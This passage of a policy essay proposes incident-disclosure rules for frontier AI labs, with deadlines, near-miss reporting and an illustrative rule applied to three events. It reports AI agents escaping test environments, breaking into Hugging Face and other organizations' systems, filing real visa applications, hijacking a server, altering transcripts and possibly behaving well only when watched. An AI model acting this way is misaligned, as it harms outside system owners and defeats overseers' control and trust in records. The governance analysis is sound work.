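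If California's suit survives an early attempt to dismiss it, the state will be able to demand internal messages and question employees under oath. The state could then find out why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue on 27 June. The public might not learn the answer until a trial, because companies often persuade courts to keep such material confidential, and a settlement could leave most of it unpublished.

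## What disclosure rules should require

California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, adds GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, but the European rules do not require anyone outside the company to investigate. The argument for a stronger duty has four premises:

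- Outsiders can suffer harm without knowing it.
- The developer holds most of the evidence.
- Developers disclose unevenly when they are free to choose.
- Disclosing in stages can limit the risks of disclosure.

All four are largely true, but they support a duty to tell victims more strongly than a duty to tell everyone.

### Harm that the victim cannot see

Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the intrusions, and Services Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach by itself. A victim that doesn't know about an intrusion can't change its passwords, check its data or warn its customers.

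Even a harmless event can matter to the owner of a system. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website in May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form and used that. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems were never compromised. This looks more like misuse of an open service than unauthorized access, but the department still had an interest in knowing which applications were false.

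Victims need to know about an incident so they can repair the damage, but this does not justify telling the public about every incident, because most people have nothing to repair. Publication can be justified for other reasons: a victim may hold data about people it has not warned, other companies may have the same weakness, and legislators can't judge whether testing is safe if they never hear about its failures.

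### Evidence in the developer's hands

In the Hugging Face case, only OpenAI could read the agents' instructions and reasoning. Outsiders sometimes find traces that a developer has missed or kept quiet about, as they did on the German wiki, but those traces rarely show which model was responsible or what it had been asked to do.

The developer's position is also a reason to distrust its first conclusions. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the laboratory has the fastest access to the evidence and strong commercial and political reasons to settle on a coherent story too early. The risk of early error is a good reason not to require a full explanation within days, because finding out why a model acted as it did can take weeks of experiments.

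A first notice to a victim should include only facts from the developer's records. The victim needs to know which system the agent entered, when, and with which account, and the developer can usually find this in a log. The notice should leave out the agent's motives because the victim doesn't need them explained.

Developers also worry about trade secrets. A notice to a victim need not contain any, because the victim has no use for details of how the developer trained the model. A report on the causes of an incident may need such details. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, want clear confidentiality rules so that companies can share them with officials without revealing them to rivals. Such rules would answer most of the objection, provided that someone other than the developer decides what counts as a secret.

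### Uneven disclosure and the fear of lawsuits

Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* objects that developers largely decide for themselves how to disclose incidents. The results varied greatly in 2026, even within one company. OpenAI notified Hugging Face promptly but was late to notify Services Australia.

Most other governments have not filled this gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious incident reporting. Only 27 were provisions that require or recommend reporting, and the other 78 were confirmed absences of any such provision. Australia had 45 provisions across the areas of AI governance that the study covered, but only two concerned serious incidents.

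Voluntary disclosure puts the most open companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A common minimum would reduce that disadvantage, though a company that has to report might have its lawyers write as little as possible. Voluntary disclosure has arguably worked rather well, since OpenAI's August report contains far more than California's law would have required.

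Legal liability is the most serious objection. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI identified itself, and it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. California later based much of its lawsuit on OpenAI's August report. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that reporting could lead to litigation and that a proposal with this effect would be unlikely to become law.

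Legislators could keep compulsory reports out of damages suits, as US law does with National Transportation Safety Board accident reports. The victim could still sue and obtain the underlying logs. Protecting the developer from liability for the intrusion itself would go too far, because the victim would then have to pay for damage caused by someone else's test.

### The incentive not to look

If the duty to disclose begins when a developer discovers an incident, developers have a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its first three cases only because it decided to review 141,006 old runs, and a company that expected every finding to count against it might not have done the review. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If an assessment can trigger a duty to report, but no law sets a minimum standard for assessments, a company benefits from doing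 them badly or not at all.

Disclosure rules should also require laboratories to monitor tests and search their records. Penalties should be much higher for failing to search than for reporting late, and officials should not treat a high number of reports as proof of bad conduct. A drop in reports can also be a bad sign. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about a US bill called the FRONTIER Act, points out that if every escape from a test environment requires a report, a laboratory could reduce its total by training models that don't try to escape, or models that try only when nobody is watching. Outsiders would see the same drop in either case.

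### Attack methods and staged disclosure

An account of a break-in can help the next intruder. Security researchers have long handled this risk by telling the maker of the faulty software first and publishing details only after a repair or an agreed delay, often 90 days. OpenAI disclosed the July intrusion in similar stages, from its first notice to the detailed report in August.

Staging disclosure does not remove all the risk. Some owners never install repairs, and attackers can learn where to look from even a general description. But a report that withholds too much is less useful to defenders. Jessica Hebenstreit, a security expert quoted by IANS, complained that OpenAI urged defenders in its August report to learn from the incident without describing what they could do. The public version of a report should therefore describe the kind of weakness and the remedy, but omit the steps of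 the attack.

### What should trigger a report

American state laws mostly require reports only after death, injury or enormous damage. Arnold and Llerena object that the government would almost certainly already know about an incident on that scale, and that the remaining trigger, deception by a model, depends on facts that only an investigation can establish. They would require reports of model theft or loss of control even when no harm results. They would also include events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security.

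Proposals differ on which incidents developers should have to report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites Dixon and Frase as supporters of mandatory reports on every incident and near miss, regardless of severity. One reason to require this is that small harms can add up to a serious one that no single report would reveal. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests "any unwanted harm to legal rights" as an example of a clear trigger, though lawyers could dispute what that covers. Thierer would focus on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities, because he thinks sweeping requirements would burden developers and produce information that isn't very useful.

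Thierer's worry about useless reports is reasonable. Axios reported tens of thousands of problematic episodes at the laboratories and elsewhere. An office that received 10,000 separate reports a year would have to read about 40 every working day. But many of these episodes share a cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms already combine related incidents with the same root cause. A similar rule for AI would let OpenAI cover 17,000 wiki posts in one report. Anthropic would have sent the authority one report about the misunderstanding with Irregular, and one notice to each of the three victims.

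Entry into somebody else's system is a better trigger for disclosure than harm or deception. A laboratory can often confirm it quickly from logs, it doesn't depend on what the model intended, and it identifies a person or company who needs to know. This trigger would miss dangerous events inside a laboratory, such as the agents' attack on OpenAI's own cluster, so a rule also needs to cover those.

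### Deadlines and recipients

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* proposes deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Arnold and Llerena would allow a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the developer has dealt with the incident. They think many events, including the Hugging Face intrusion, could have relatively relaxed deadlines so the company can concentrate on repairs.

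Rules should set a shorter deadline for notifying a victim whose server is still open than for reporting to officials who are studying the risks of AI. If OpenAI had told Services Australia within 24 hours of documenting the breach, the message would have arrived by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. Anthropic would also have missed a 24-hour deadline in July, because it completed its search on a Friday and sent its notices on the Monday. It is reasonable to expect a company that runs hacking tests over a weekend to have someone available to send notices.

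How a notice is worded and where it is sent also matter, as OpenAI's email about Medicare showed. A rule should require the developer to state plainly that its agent entered the system and to confirm that a responsible person has read the notice.

Other laboratories and testers need a separate channel for warnings, because they may be about to make the same mistake. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked outside systems during a test. Between 25 and 28 July, agents running on the same model acted outside the permitted limits in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic warned the institute privately, but a prompt warning could have given the testers a reason to stop or watch more closely. A warning sent at a three-day deadline would have come too late to prevent most of this activity.

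Reports to the authorities are useful only if they reach people who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of models used internally, because the federal government usually has more expertise in national security. They also want officials to be able to warn other companies that have the same software flaw. The public can be told later than officials and affected companies, but it should still be told. Arnold and Llerena credit outside experts, including employees of rival laboratories, with publicly asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face intrusion.

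### Contents, records and corrections

Three days after OpenAI's first statement, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) listed questions the company should answer, including which models took part, what task they had, how they got out and into Hugging Face, what they accessed, and whether they altered public models that other people download. Anyone who uses the platform urgently needs an answer to the last question.

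Arnold and Llerena add questions, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper, that help outsiders judge how alarming an incident is. These cover how hard it was to escape from the test environment, whether the instructions pushed the model towards this behaviour, how the model's safeguards differed from those of public models, and how difficult the model was to stop. Arnold and Llerena would also ask whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. An honest answer in July would have had to mention the alert of 27 June.

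*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) groups the causes of incidents into three types: factors in the system, such as dangerous training data; factors in its surroundings, such as hidden instructions planted by an attacker; and errors in the agent's thinking, such as misreading a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. The paper recommends that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

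As soon as staff suspect an incident, a laboratory should have to preserve the prompts, transcripts, files, network logs and a sealed copy of the model. It must also protect these records from the agents, because agents altered some of the July transcripts. METR argued in October that tools for observing AI systems should count as critical security infrastructure, since models are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Keeping everything from every run would be very expensive and could expose users' private conversations, so the requirement should cover only material relevant to the incident.

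Early reports will contain mistakes even if they keep to the facts. Dated corrections, sent to everyone who received the first version, would make early reporting safer.

### Near misses and confidential reports

Hardly anyone publishes near misses voluntarily, but METR (2026) did so in August. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally exposed. METR called both events near misses and spent more on security as a result. The disclosure was also useful to laboratories, because METR holds confidential information about their models.

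Aviation learns from near misses in two ways. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites an international aviation standard that requires authorities to investigate them without assigning blame. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and others can also send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system, so reports do not go directly to the regulator, and NASA removes details that identify the sender. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

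*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in other fields allow anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests giving firms that disclose near misses protection from liability or credit with regulators.

The aviation model would need changes for AI. Only a few companies run hundreds of hacking agents at once, so removing the sender's name may not hide who sent a report, as it can when thousands of pilots could describe similar mistakes. Officials could publish combined findings instead of individual cases. A channel open to employees as well as companies would be particularly valuable. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May could have used it if the company's own managers had not responded.

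### When an outside review becomes compulsory

METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and outsiders to investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena propose giving a federal body the power to conduct such investigations. It could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would open an investigation only when clear triggers were met and would limit it to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several inquiries at once.

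These limits are mostly sensible, but "bound to the incident" could repeat a weakness of the August review. If the incident is defined as only the attack on Hugging Face, investigators might have to ignore the May warnings. The body should be able to investigate causes however early they arose.

The rule for when an investigation starts has to be simple enough that nobody can spend months arguing about it. Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident, and significant events in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An AI body could not investigate every escape, but it could investigate every case in which someone copies a frontier model's weights, agents take administrator control of an outsider's live systems, or a cause the developer has already reported leads to another incident. The August review used about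 $400,000 worth of computing, so 20 reviews of that size a year would use about $8 million worth, plus staff, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### Positions of the main parties

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report certain kinds of imminent risk. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

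Regular outside reviews would substantially improve on current American law. But the bill would override some state laws on incident reporting, so its value depends on how it defines a major incident. If the definition required harm on the scale needed to block a model, Anthropic's break-ins would not qualify.

OpenAI wrote in an August post that the risks extend beyond one company and that it would keep sharing what it learns. It promised clearer internal rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop or restart a run. Those rules address the failures of May and June, but they don't entitle outsiders to be notified. OpenAI took no position in the post on a legal duty to disclose. In October it went further and promised the Australian parliament that it would notify affected parties immediately, but that promise is voluntary.

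The US administration has called firmly for disclosure but has so far issued no binding rule. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting to the federal government. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Tam's *United States*, a legal commentary summarized in November, concludes that the administration has largely favoured voluntary safeguards and that none of the bipartisan bills on incident reports and audits has become law. A requirement to disclose incidents "immediately" is also hard to enforce unless somebody defines when the obligation begins.

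Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents and regular independent testing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* asks Congress to open an inquiry. Senator Hawley has sent OpenAI 16 questions, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes proposals by other members of Congress to let federal authorities halt AI models and to require security audits by accredited auditors. Officials with the power to halt a model would still need someone to tell them when there was a reason to use it.

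### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration and does not come from any bill. All its deadlines except the quarterly report's run from the moment the developer has reason to believe an event has occurred.

1. A developer has a duty to report if someone copies its model weights or uses one of its restricted models without permission, or if one of its agents enters another organization's systems without permission. Nobody needs to have suffered harm.
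2. Within 24 hours, the developer tells the owner of each affected system what it knows.
3. Within 24 hours, it warns suppliers, testers and other laboratories that it knows to be at risk from the same cause.
4. Within 72 hours, it sends the authority a factual notice, and within 60 days a full report on the causes. One report may cover all events with the same cause.
5. Within 30 days, it publishes a summary without usable attack details or the names of victims who object. It dates every correction.
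6. It preserves the relevant records and a sealed copy of the model until the authority releases them.
7. Within 15 days of the end of each quarter, it confidentially reports near misses, grouped by cause, with the number of runs. These include escapes in which the agent entered nobody else's systems.
8. An outside body investigates if someone copied weights, if agents took administrator control of an outsider's live systems, or if a reported cause leads to another incident within a year.

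The table applies the rule to three events. The blocked attempt happened on 6 July, when three requests to outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt package server failed.

| | Mythos Preview access | Hugging Face intrusion | Blocked attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines run from | 21 April at the latest | 20 July | 30 September, the end of the quarter |
| Owners of affected systems | The supplier, by 22 April | Hugging Face, by 21 July; other owners within a day of discovery | No notice |
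| Others at risk | The supplier's other customers, by 22 April | The server's maker and laboratories known to use it in the same way, by 21 July | No notice |
| Authority | Notice by 24 April, full report by 20 June | Notice by 23 July, full report by 18 September | Confidential quarterly report by 15 October |
| Public | Summary by 21 May | Summary by 19 August | Nothing |
| Compulsory outside review | No | Yes | No |

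In the Mythos case, the public learned of the access from Bloomberg a month before the rule would have required a summary. The rule would also have required an account of how the group got in and whether Anthropic had shut it out, which Anthropic does not appear to have published. But the rule would require the same notices if two colleagues at an approved company shared a login, which is too much. The authority could move such minor cases to the quarterly report. Elsewhere the rule is too weak. It would not cover the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Chinese developers, which used ordinary models, although the loss may have been much larger than in the Mythos case.

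OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public well before the rule's deadlines. The rule would mainly have changed what came afterwards, because an outside body would have set the scope of the review and OpenAI would have had to keep the main model available for supervised experiments.

The rule would have done too little about the warnings before July. Agents reached the internet on 26 May, and an OpenAI team saw signs of this around then. Because the rule treats an escape without an outside victim as a near miss, the report would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Successful escapes should therefore come under the 72-hour deadline, which would have produced a notice around the end of May. Grouping escapes by cause would keep the number of reports manageable. The authority would still have needed staff who could recognize the significance of the message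 board, which OpenAI's leaders had missed.

The blocked attempt harmed nobody, and urgent reports on every blocked connection would overwhelm any authority, because network controls constantly block unwanted traffic. A quarterly report in October seems about right for most such events, but these three requests went through a server that agents had recently hijacked, and agents got out through it two days later. No report to an authority would have helped that quickly. IANS recommends that companies define in advance which attempts to bypass controls count as incidents, and that they isolate the agent before investigating. OpenAI needed such a rule on 6 July, and it also needed someone watching the server.
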